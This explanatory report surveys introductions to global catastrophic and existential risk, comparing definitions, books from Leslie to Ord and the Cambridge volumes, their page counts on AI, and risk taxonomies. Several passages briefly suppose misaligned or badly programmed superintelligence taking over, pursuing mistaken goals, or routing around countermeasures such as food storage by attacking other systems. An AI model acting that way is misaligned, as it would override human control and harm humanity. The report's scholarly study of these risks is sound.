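# Introductions to global catastrophic and existential risk: what they cover, how they treat AI, and whether they persuade AI sceptics

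## What do "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" mean?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms humanity on a global scale. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and extreme climate change. Recent writers usually add artificial intelligence (AI), often meaning misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

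Since the 1990s, scholars, governments and teachers have produced a few introductions to global catastrophic and existential risk for general readers. Some readers doubt that AI is such a risk. Researchers have only partly tested whether an introduction can change their minds, because nearly all the experiments used short texts or talks about AI alone. Whether an introduction can persuade these readers also depends on what exactly they doubt, and authors have not settled on one meaning for either term.

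### How much harm makes a catastrophe global?

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) write in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays by specialists, that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They exclude an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region of the world escapes untouched. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range in between vague.

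Ten million deaths is not a very high threshold by historical standards. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Their definition covers serious damage to human well-being, not only deaths, and they mention economic collapse and "worldwide tyrannies" as possible examples.

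Forecasters and survey designers tend to want a definition based on something they can count, and they often choose the death of at least 10% of humanity, usually within a few years. In a population of about 8 billion, that is 800 million deaths, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper marker of 10 million. Neither world war came close to killing 10% of humanity. People who disagree about everything else can still agree on whether such an event happened, but the definition excludes harms other than death.

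The United States Congress put both terms into law in December 2022, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on such risks every ten years. *Title 6—Domestic Security*, govinfo's published text of the federal code, defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), had "harm, set back, or destroy". The removal of "destroy" probably changes little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it.

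Academics have not agreed on a number either. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a collection mostly by researchers with ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives three criteria and requires only one of them: a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies together cannot control; significant harm at the global scale, such as a large and sudden fall in population; or the failure of critical global systems. All three are much stricter than the World Economic Forum's definition of "global risk", which the book also quotes and which requires only a significant negative impact on several countries or industries.

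### Why an existential catastrophe can have survivors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (a person, a locality, all of humanity) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Terminal harms to one person include death, but also severe permanent brain damage or a lifetime in prison, which leaves the person alive but takes away nearly everything life might have held. Bostrom applied the same idea to humanity as a whole, defining an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

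The second half of that definition includes outcomes that some people survive. Bostrom would call it an existential disaster if civilisation collapsed and the survivors never regained present levels of technology, perhaps because their ancestors had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach. Writers now usually call this case unrecoverable collapse. He would also count a repressive world government stable enough to last forever. A regime like the Nazi Reich that ruled for a decade would be "extremely horrible" but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

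Taken literally, the first half of the definition would not cover an AI wiping out humanity, because the AI would itself be "Earth-originating intelligent life". Bostrom evidently did not read it that way, because he listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) among the causes of sudden extinction. The second half covers the case anyway, provided the AI's future would be worth much less than the one it replaced.

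Eleven years later, Bostrom tightened the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Extinction now had to be "premature", meaning that it came before humanity was close to the greatest technological ability it could feasibly attain. The loss of potential became a loss of potential for "desirable future development". He also noted that "humanity" did not have to mean *Homo sapiens*. People could gradually change themselves into a different species without this being a disaster. He thought it might be a disaster to permanently prevent all such changes.

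Bostrom distinguishes existential risks from other global catastrophes, even though a war that killed half of humanity would already be worse than anything in history. His reason comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger than the step from peace to 99%, because it also removes everyone who would have lived later. Most people think the first step is bigger. Bostrom estimates how many future lives are at stake. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (one part in 10^8) would then be worth a hundred million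 lives in expectation.

The arithmetic depends on Bostrom's stated premises that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place. A reader who rejects any of these can still use the definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic make this point in the 2008 volume, where how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser one depends on how much weight possible future people deserve.

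In *The Precipice*, the best-known popular book on the subject, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He lists three ways this could happen: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse that leaves humans without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. In the introduction he excludes new dark ages from his subject, much as Bostrom had classed them as endurable so long as they pass. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do most good), also distinguishes existential catastrophe from extinction. Under its definition, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people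 recover is a global catastrophe.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do not match perfectly. Bostrom's 2013 list of existential outcomes includes permanent stagnation, which covers a civilisation that levels off and never reaches technological maturity. If people lived in peace and comfort for ten thousand generations with roughly today's technology, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe. It is hard to see it as one of Ord's dystopias, though one could argue that most of humanity's potential would be lost. Beard and colleagues seem to have such cases in mind when they say that the definition rests on assumptions about which futures are desirable. They suggest that it might be best to treat extinction risk and existential risk separately.

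Congress had already gone further in that direction with a 2022 law that defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so collapse and dystopia do not count. People probably use the term the same way in everyday speech, and Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion had dealt only with extinction.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also objects to the vocabulary on moral grounds. It correctly points out that in Bostrom's scheme genocide is by definition not an existential risk, because it strikes one people and not the whole species, and that violence on a planetary scale falls into the lesser class of catastrophe. Bostrom anticipated the objection. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and he classed genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it.

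Both terms cover natural risks, which would exist without human activity, and anthropogenic risks, which human activity creates. An asteroid impact is natural, while nuclear war and an engineered pandemic are anthropogenic. The distinction matters mainly because humans have survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom (2013) thinks it unlikely that any of these natural risks will wipe out humanity in the next hundred. Humans have no such record with nuclear weapons or future technologies. The two categories can overlap, since a new virus may come from an animal but spread widely because of air travel and crowded cities.

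### Three events, several verdicts

In a world of 8 billion people, a pandemic that kills 1% would kill 80 million, and a nuclear war that kills 30% would kill 2.4 billion. A worldwide tyranny that never ends could kill relatively few.

| Definition | Pandemic, 1% die | Nuclear war, 30% die | Permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic: Bostrom and Cirkovic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global catastrophic: 10% rule | No | Yes | No |
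| Global catastrophic: US law of 2022 | Probably | Yes | Arguable |
| Global catastrophic: Beard and colleagues | Probably | Yes | Arguable |
| Existential: Bostrom | No | Only if civilisation never recovers | Yes |
| Existential: Ord | No | Only if civilisation never recovers | Yes |
| Existential: US law of 2022 | No | No | No |

The pandemic's 80 million deaths would be eight times Bostrom and Cirkovic's marker but 720 million short of the 10% rule. They would very likely satisfy the law, because Congress listed severe global pandemics among its example threats, although the law gives no deciding figure. It is less clear whether the tyranny would qualify. Congress's examples include nothing like it, but one could fairly say that it sets civilisation back.

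The nuclear war is harder to classify, because whether it is existential depends on what happens to the roughly 5.6 billion survivors rather than on the death toll. Harvests might fail for years under the smoke, and too little knowledge might survive to rebuild. Bostrom regarded an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential *risk* because nobody could be sure how these things would turn out. He did not count a smaller exchange, say between India and Pakistan, as one. So a war can pose an existential risk beforehand even if it is clear two centuries later that it was not an existential catastrophe.

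The tyranny raises the same problem of timing. In its tenth year, nobody living under it can know that it will last for ever. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether an existential catastrophe should be judged by how the future actually turns out (*ex post*) or by the prospects at the time (*ex ante*). An *ex ante* concept could be defined by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, and the two can differ. Suppose the regime leaves humanity one chance in a hundred of ever getting free. The expected value of the future has fallen sharply, but a good future is still possible, so on a strict reading the potential is still there.

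### Who is an AI sceptic?

In this report, an AI sceptic is someone who gives a very low probability to AI causing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, whatever they think of AI's other harms. In ordinary conversation the term might mean someone who thinks AI is overrated or just dislikes it. The definition here includes a researcher who has spent years documenting biased hiring software and finds talk of extinction a distraction, and an engineer who expects AI to be extremely powerful but manageable. Some of the best evidence about sceptics concerns superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

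The definitions matter because a sceptic can consistently doubt that AI poses one of these risks while accepting that it poses another. A sceptic who thinks it quite plausible that AI will help someone build a pathogen that kills 20 million people already accepts a global catastrophic risk from AI by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard, but not by the 10% rule. If an experimenter asks only about extinction, this sceptic will give a probability close to zero, and the experimenter won't learn about the worry over the pathogen.

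Tyranny complicates the overlap between the two terms. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom suggested that advanced surveillance might make a world government secure against revolt, and that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could impose its values on everyone. The second scenario doesn't require misaligned AI, since the superintelligence does what the group wants. Someone who finds it believable but gives almost no probability to extinction or collapse could be an AI sceptic and still accept an existential risk from AI in Bostrom's and Ord's sense.

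Bostrom and Cirkovic use "risk" to include subjective risks, which exist only because of what people do not know. Their example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the world. Most experts believe the true chance is zero, but anyone who is not certain of that faces a risk in the subjective sense. A sceptic can accept that AI poses a subjective risk without conceding much, because the question then becomes how large the risk is.

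## Which introductions exist, and how is each one built?

Introductions to these risks include books by one author, volumes of essays by specialists, reviews for governments and the United Nations, and course material such as lecture slides. They differ in how much space they give to the hazards themselves. Some authors spend much of a book on why extinction would be bad, and others on who should govern the risks. Coverage of AI ranges from no chapter to almost a third of the pages.

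### Three books by single authors, 1996 to 2004

The philosopher John Leslie wrote the earliest of these books, *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996). It covers the hazards in two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". The other five are mostly philosophy. One is on how to judge the risks, one on why human history should go on at all, two on a probability puzzle called the doomsday argument, and one on the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. No chapter title mentions AI, but *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists "computers replacing humans entirely" among the threats and notes that some people think this would be desirable.

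The doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the order of human births. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion, and suppose you can think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total is 200 billion, and one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Being this early is therefore a thousand times more likely under the shorter history, so if you began by giving that history a 1% chance, you would raise it to about 91%. The obvious weak point is the random draw, since no process selected anyone from a group that includes people not yet born.

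Despite the argument, Leslie still thought in 1999 that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. Reviewing the book for the magazine *Quill and Quire*, Allemang (1996) thought the argument took up too much space. He also thought it was easy to make people afraid of runaway science and much harder to make them understand it.

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). He said in an interview with Vision, *Our Fragile Future*, that the book grew out of talks he had given for years to students and other groups. His main claim is that new technology, especially biotechnology, will let a small group or even one person do damage that once took a state, either on purpose or by accident. He called this "terror and error". The philosopher A. C. Grayling reviewed the book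 favourably in *Apocalypse Now*, finding no scaremongering in it but a deeply disquieting conclusion.

Rees starts with new technology and leaves asteroids and other natural hazards until the sixth chapter, where they get about ten pages. AI has no chapter of its own, but superintelligent machines come up in the opening chapter as one example of how fast technology might change human life.

Posner (2004) wrote *Catastrophe* as an American federal judge known for applying economics to law. Only the first of its four chapters is about the hazards, starting with natural catastrophes and moving on to scientific accidents, other unintended disasters and deliberate attacks. The other three cover why people do so little about these risks, how to evaluate the risks and possible responses, and how to reduce the danger. According to the jacket, Posner thought that neither scientists nor politicians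 ignorant of science could be trusted to handle catastrophe on their own, and wanted lawyers, economists and psychologists to help.

Posner's main tool is cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss and compares the result with the cost of prevention. For example, a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing six billion people amounts to 600 expected deaths a year, which could justify an expensive precaution. The publisher's list of extinction events that he thought likely enough to study includes asteroids, runaway warming, self-replicating nanomachines, engineered smallpox and particle accelerators. AI is not on the list and has no heading in the book's table of contents. The book-review site Complete Review quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who expected ordinary readers to find the book repetitive but urged them to take its message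 seriously.

### Twenty-six experts, then one philosopher

Bostrom and Cirkovic brought 26 experts together for their 2008 volume. Rees wrote the foreword, Posner contributed a chapter, and the editors thanked Leslie for getting them interested in extreme risk many years earlier. They wanted to reach academics who know only one of the risks, policy analysts, activists, people working in insurance, finance or business, and anyone curious about what could go wrong in the modern world.

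The editors give two reasons for covering these risks in one book, after asking whether it was as unfocused as a volume on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". First, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and other particles into the atmosphere and affect the climate, so research on one helps with the others. Second, attention and money are limited, and people who look at one danger in isolation may become fixated on it or support a precaution that makes another danger worse.

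*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) has 519 pages of main text, including a 172-page background part on subjects such as astrophysics, cognitive biases and insurance. The hazards follow in roughly Posner's order, from nature to unintended consequences to hostile acts. AI comes under unintended consequences, between pandemics and particle accelerators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the safety of advanced AI, wrote the 38-page AI chapter, the second longest in the book after one of 48 pages on nuclear terrorism. The book gives less space to asteroids (16 pages) and climate change (22).

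In 1996, Leslie's publisher advertised the "first comprehensive survey" of potential catastrophes. In 2017, another publisher advertised Phil Torres's *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks* as the "first scholarly survey" of existential risks. The book covers risks from asteroids and climate change to molecular nanotechnology and machine superintelligence, argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among humanity's highest moral priorities, and analyses strategies for doing so.

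Ord made a similar moral case three years later, for a much wider audience. In *The Precipice*, he argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time, because humanity's power to destroy itself has grown much faster than its wisdom. He says he ruthlessly cut jargon, technical detail and academic qualifications from the main text and put them in endnotes and appendices.

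Ord introduces the thesis with a story from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped warning charges near a Soviet submarine that had been out of radio contact. The captain did not know whether war had begun, and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough to authorise a launch on any of the three other submarines in the group. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he refused.

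The rest of the book has three parts. The first is about what is at stake. The second covers natural risks, then risks humans have already created, then future risks, including a section on misaligned AI (pages 137 to 149). In the third, Ord compares and combines the risks and proposes ways to reduce them. He admits that the subject is too wide for any one person and thanks dozens of researchers who advised him and checked his work.

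### The Cambridge volumes

Beard and colleagues published *The Era of Global Risk* for the tenth anniversary of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Rees, one of its editors, hoped that its "clear format and style" would spread an informed awareness of the issues. Unlike Ord, the editors spend little time on why anyone should care. They mention that philosophers have argued for a duty to reduce these risks on utilitarian and several other grounds, but assume that most people, given the choice, would want to protect themselves and others.

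The first five of the ten chapters cover the history of the field, models of how societies collapse, the governance of science, global justice, and how to include more kinds of people in the work. The title of the justice chapter, "Beyond 'Error and Terror'", refers to a phrase Rees used twenty years earlier. The second half covers natural hazards, ecological breakdown and biotechnology, and ends with two chapters on AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces the history of thinking about AI as a danger to humanity. The final chapter, by Matthijs Maas and two co-authors, discusses military AI.

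*An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), a later and larger collection from the same centre, is more about how to study global risks than about which hazard might kill everyone. The first of its four sections contains criticism of how the field has thought about risk. In that section, "Democratising Risk" criticises the field's original approach as "techno-utopian" and elitist, and calls for more participatory methods. The second section covers research methods, the third applies them to volcanoes, climate change, bioengineering and AI, and the fourth covers policy. Two chapters are mainly about AI, one on ways to explore possible AI futures and the other on early warning signs that AI is about to become much more powerful.

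### Official reviews and course slides

Governments and international bodies have also commissioned introductions. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the assessment that the 2022 law required, which came out in 2024 and covered AI as one of six hazards. A United Nations office for disaster risk and the International Science Council, a body representing scientists worldwide, asked two Cambridge researchers for a more basic introduction. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) covers definitions and classifications, then devotes about nine of its 22 pages of text to who is responsible for managing the risks. No hazard has its own section. AI comes first in the paper's list of areas that the field's research institutes work on.

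Course material can be much shorter. *Introduction to Existential Risks*, a set of 28 slides, follows Ord's scheme closely. One slide lists eleven risks, including "unaligned AI", and the next three repeat the list while adding Ord's estimates. Eleven more slides give reasons to care, from the billions of people alive now to humanity's possible cosmic significance, and four explain why the risks are neglected. The deck ends with careers and books, so it serves to recruit as well as teach.

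Some of Ord's precision gets lost at this length. Near the end, a slide presents his total estimate for the century as the risk of "human extinction", but he was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which is a wider category. A student who remembers only the slide will think Ord considers extinction more likely than he does.

### How many pages does AI get?

The AI page counts in the table run from the start of a chapter or section on AI to the page before the next chapter or section, including references. Percentages are shares of the main text's numbered pages, excluding prefaces, afterwords and indexes. Passing mentions in other chapters do not count, so the figures probably understate the coverage of AI in the books by Rees and Leslie.

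| Introduction | Intended readers | Main claim or aim | Order | Space for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | General readers and philosophers | Extinction may be close, and it matters | Hazards, ethics, doomsday argument | No chapter |
| Rees, 2003 | General readers | Technology lets a few people cause disaster | Technology, nature, environment, physics experiments | No chapter |
| Posner, 2004 | Policymakers, general readers | Weigh catastrophic risks by cost and benefit | Nature, accidents, attacks, then policy | No chapter |
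| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Academics, professionals, laypeople | Study the risks together | Background, nature, unintended harm, hostile acts | 38 of 519 pages (7%) |
| Torres, 2017 | Newcomers to the field | Avoiding existential catastrophe is a top moral priority | Asteroids and climate through to nanotechnology and AI | One of the main hazards |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | General readers | Safeguarding the future is the challenge of our time | Stakes, risks (natural to future), strategy | 13 pages |
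| Beard and colleagues, 2023 | General readers | Understand and manage extreme risks | History, collapse, governance, justice, then hazards | 84 of 284 pages (30%) |
| Beard and Hobson, 2024 | Readers interested in research | Replace single-disaster stories with wider analysis | Concepts, methods, cases, policy | Two chapters |
| Sundaram and Mani, 2025 | Disaster-risk officials | Explain the terms and who governs the risks | Definitions, classification, governance | No section |
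| *Introduction to Existential Risks*, slides | Students | The risks are large and neglected | Risks, reasons to care, careers | One of 11 listed risks |

AI's 30% share of *The Era of Global Risk* depends heavily on the 48-page chapter on military AI, without which it would be 13%. The other AI chapter, by Burden and colleagues, is 36 pages long, slightly shorter than Yudkowsky's in 2008. The share is also larger because the whole book is little more than half as long as the 2008 volume. Still, the emphasis did change between the two books. In 2008 two chapters, totalling 69 pages, were about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, while in 2023 no chapter title mentions nuclear weapons.

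The percentage of *The Precipice* devoted to AI depends heavily on whether you count its long endnotes and appendices. Its thirteen pages on AI are about a third of what Yudkowsky had, but they have circulated more widely than a chapter normally would. One admirer, who had been looking for a short explanation that could work for anyone, copied them into a post on the forum LessWrong, *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, and recommended printing them out.

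The three books with clear page numbers cover AI late, starting on page 137 of *The Precipice*, page 201 of the 2023 volume and page 308 of the 2008 volume. AI comes after nuclear war and climate change in *The Precipice*, and after natural hazards and pandemics or biotechnology in the two edited volumes. Someone who reads straight through has therefore accepted or rejected many of the book's other claims before reaching AI.

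### One thesis or many authors

Most of these works follow one of two designs. In the first, a single author argues for one thesis and compares the risks on a common scale, as Ord does. In the second, of which the two Cambridge volumes are the clearest examples, many authors each take a subject, and the book as a whole stresses the weaknesses that turn a shock into a catastrophe, the institutions that might prevent one, and the injustice in who suffers. The 2008 volume falls between the two designs because it has many authors but arranges most of its chapters by hazard.

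The designs partly reflect the history of the field. Sundaram and Mani, following Beard and Torres, divide that history into three overlapping waves. Concerned scientists, from atomic-age physicists to Rees, tended to start from one hazard and warn the public about it. Philosophers around Bostrom then asked what was at stake for humanity's whole future. More recent researchers from many disciplines study how a failure spreads through connected systems. Ord's book belongs mainly with the philosophers, while the Cambridge volumes show the influence of the systems researchers.

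Volcanoes best illustrate the case for the Cambridge design. Beard and Hobson describe a study in their anthology that maps active volcanoes against concentrations of the world's factories and transport routes. A fairly small eruption near one of these concentrations could do global harm, while a bigger one elsewhere might not. In the field's terms, the eruption is the hazard, the world's reliance on a few routes is a vulnerability, and the location of those routes next to the volcano creates the exposure. Ranking volcanoes by explosive power would miss this. It would also miss some cheap remedies that don't depend on stopping the eruption, such as companies having a second shipping route.

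Beard and Hobson go further and criticise the stories people tell about catastrophe. In the myth of the great flood, a single disaster comes from outside, humanity has brought it on itself, and one man who knows in advance saves a remnant. They see the same plot in talk of an AI built too hastily that wipes out humanity, or of bunkers for the survivors of a nuclear winter. Ord's submarine story also depends on one man, although Arkhipov prevents the disaster instead of escaping it. Beard and Hobson want stories about slow processes and widely shared resilience. They concede that "these are not such good stories" and will never hold people's attention as well.

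That is a serious drawback for an introduction. A book with one thesis can start with a submarine in 1962 and end with a conclusion about the next century, and the reader knows at each step what the argument is for. It also answers the question Beard and Hobson say people ask them most often, which is what to worry about most. They think this is a bad question, since survival doesn't depend on predicting the right disaster. But people who have to divide a budget between vaccines and asteroid surveys need some answer to it. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave this need as a reason for treating the risks together, though none of the chapter titles in their volume suggests a ranking.

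A single author is unlikely to be an expert on every risk. Ord's advisers could catch mistakes, but his comparison of AI with nuclear war still rests on one philosopher's judgement of computer science and military strategy. An edited volume can give each subject to a specialist and can include disagreement. The 2008 book has Yudkowsky's chapter on AI as a global risk, but it also gives some grounds for doubt in James Hughes's chapter on apocalyptic thinking, which includes a section on belief in a technological "singularity", a point at which AI transforms the world.

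*The Era of Global Risk* covers a broad range of topics, with chapters on global justice and inclusion, but most of its contributors have ties to one centre at the University of Cambridge. Authorship across the field is also concentrated in a few countries. Sundaram and Mani searched an academic database for publications up to 2024 and found that authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of them and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

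The two designs have different weaknesses for an AI sceptic. Ord attributes most of this century's existential risk to emerging technologies, including AI, so a reader who rejects his view of AI has to reject much of his total as well. The case for taking the other risks seriously would still hold. A sceptic can skip the last two chapters of *The Era of Global Risk* and lose nothing from the other eight, but could also finish the book without reading an argument that AI deserves more attention than volcanoes.

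## How do they sort the risks into categories?

An engineered pandemic that kills everyone is a "bang" in Bostrom's scheme and a "future risk" in Ord's. The labels differ because Bostrom asked how humanity's story might end, while Ord asked where the danger comes from. Other researchers have asked how harm spreads, which weaknesses let it spread, and when someone could still stop it. Two risks that one scheme groups together can be far apart in another, and a scheme can leave some risks out altogether.

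### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories by outcome. Three of them depend on the idea of "posthumanity", a future stage at which people or their successors have far greater abilities than anyone has today. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, humans survive in some form but can never reach posthumanity, perhaps because a world government has permanently stopped technological progress. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person copies his mind into a computer, makes himself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and remakes the world to suit himself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value, for instance because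 evolution favours descendants who use all their resources to colonise more space.

Bostrom ranked the bangs in rough order of probability, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation that humans might be living in third, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered virus fifth. Asteroids and comets came tenth. He left out supervolcanoes because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity, and he thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

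In 2013 he replaced the four categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, and measured them against technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Under permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Under flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is badly and irreversibly wrong. Under subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them. These correspond only roughly to the old categories. For example, if deaths slightly outnumbered births for a thousand years until nobody was left, that would clearly be human extinction, but it would be too slow to count as a bang, and it would not be a crunch because a crunch needs survivors.

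Sorting risks by outcome shows how much would be lost, but not much about the causes. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence twice in the 2002 paper, as a bang if it annihilates humanity and as a shriek if it takes over and pursues its mistaken goals. A virus and a swarm of tiny robots are both bangs, although they would have to be prevented in different ways. Sundaram and Mani, writing for disaster-risk officials, find schemes based on causes and processes more informative because they help officials decide what to prevent.

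### Natural, anthropogenic and future risks

Ord's natural risks include asteroids, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. His anthropogenic risks are nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and his future risks include engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. Humans would create most of the future risks too, so the grouping depends on both who causes the danger and whether the means to cause it exist yet. This suits Ord's purposes because the evidence differs between the groups. Geologists can count craters and date eruptions, and historians can study several decades of near misses with nuclear weapons, but there is no record of an AI takeover to study.

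Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), whose work Sundaram and Mani summarise, sorts the risks into only two groups. He thinks volcanoes, asteroids and space weather have little potential to be existential. He is much less certain about risks from human activity, such as nuclear war, biological agents and AI.

Sorting risks by origin usually puts each catastrophe in one category, which works poorly for AI. Suppose terrorists use an AI model to help design a virus that kills hundreds of millions of people. Ord's scheme would put this under engineered pandemics, leaving only misaligned AI under the AI heading. A reader who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction could then dismiss AI risk entirely, without noticing that AI also increases the risk from engineered pandemics.

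AI can also raise some risks while lowering others. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) gives the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help governments catch someone who is engineering a pandemic. It might also help a totalitarian regime identify people to repress, or make nuclear war more likely by revealing the hidden nuclear forces that a country relies on to deter attack. These three effects don't fit under any single heading in a list of dangers.

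### Which system fails, and how does the failure spread?

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), a Cambridge group that included Rees, wanted a scheme that would show what different catastrophes have in common. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* breaks each scenario into three parts: the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or contain it.

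A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The researchers sort these systems into seven groups, from basic physical conditions through cells and whole organisms up to ecosystems and technological systems such as food supply and health care. Harm can spread through nature, as when wind carries dust, or through human networks such as air travel. It can also copy itself, as viruses and computer worms do. Prevention can fail because of anything from one person's poor judgement to disputes between countries. Before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

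The main benefit of this scheme is that it reveals remedies shared by several risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic had already noted that asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars would affect the climate in similar ways. Avin and colleagues conclude that a way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. They accept that funding decisions also depend on cost, probability and effectiveness. But the overlap suggests that people who look at each hazard separately will undervalue this way of producing food.

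The scheme can also separate cases that people would group together in a simple list. A pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory let a pathogen escape. The two pandemics could be equally deadly but need different precautions. Avin and colleagues found such distinctions hard to fit into a table, so their tables cover only critical systems and methods of spread.

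Their eight example scenarios include weaponised AI but not a takeover by misaligned AI, which would be hard to classify. Unlike dust that blocks sunlight, a capable AI with its own goals might respond to a countermeasure such as storing food by attacking something else, so no one could specify in advance which system would fail or how the failure would spread.

### What makes people vulnerable?

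Liu and colleagues take the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which the example of volcanoes near trade routes illustrated, from the study of disasters. They write existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". They use "exposure" for the point where the two meet. In their formula, the risk is zero if any one of these three factors is zero. They give no units or scales for the factors, so the formula is a way of thinking about risk rather than a calculation.

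Liu and colleagues argue that most work on existential risk concentrates on hazards big enough to destroy humanity largely on their own. In a few cases that makes sense. If a physics experiment altered the laws of nature in this part of the universe, stronger institutions would not help. But a small shock could do enormous damage to a society that is fragile enough, so they want researchers to look for "existential vulnerabilities" as well as existential hazards.

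They sort vulnerabilities into four types, according to what people did or failed to do. Ontological vulnerabilities come from being human, such as needing food and air. Passive ones come from inaction, such as having no defence against asteroids. Active ones are by-products of things people have built, such as electricity grids so centralised that a solar storm could knock them out. Intentional ones are those people knowingly keep. For example, the United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, accepting some risk of accidental war to deter attack. Exposure has the same four types, and people sometimes choose it knowingly too. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remains unsafe even with better defences.

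The scheme's breadth is also a weakness. Its tables include ageing, urbanisation, high fertility, monoculture crops and hostile aliens, without showing which matter most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity makes it harder to decide on responses, and that trying to fix one vulnerability could create another.

### Three chances to stop a catastrophe

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) starts from the fact that most disasters pose essentially no risk of extinction. To kill everyone, a catastrophe has to get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. The article therefore gives each risk three labels, one for how it gets past each layer.

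A virus released by terrorists is "malicious" in origin, "cascading" because it grows step by step, and a "vector" risk because people carry it wherever they go. Each label suggests a remedy: combating extremism, detecting outbreaks early, and maintaining shelters or isolated communities that the virus might never reach. Two nuclear wars can get different labels. If a faulty warning system starts a war and the resulting nuclear winter starves everyone, that is an accident that destroys the human habitat. If a conventional war turns nuclear, the survivors never rebuild, and a later disaster kills them, that is a conflict that destroys a vital capability. Better warning systems would help prevent the accident but do little about the conflict.

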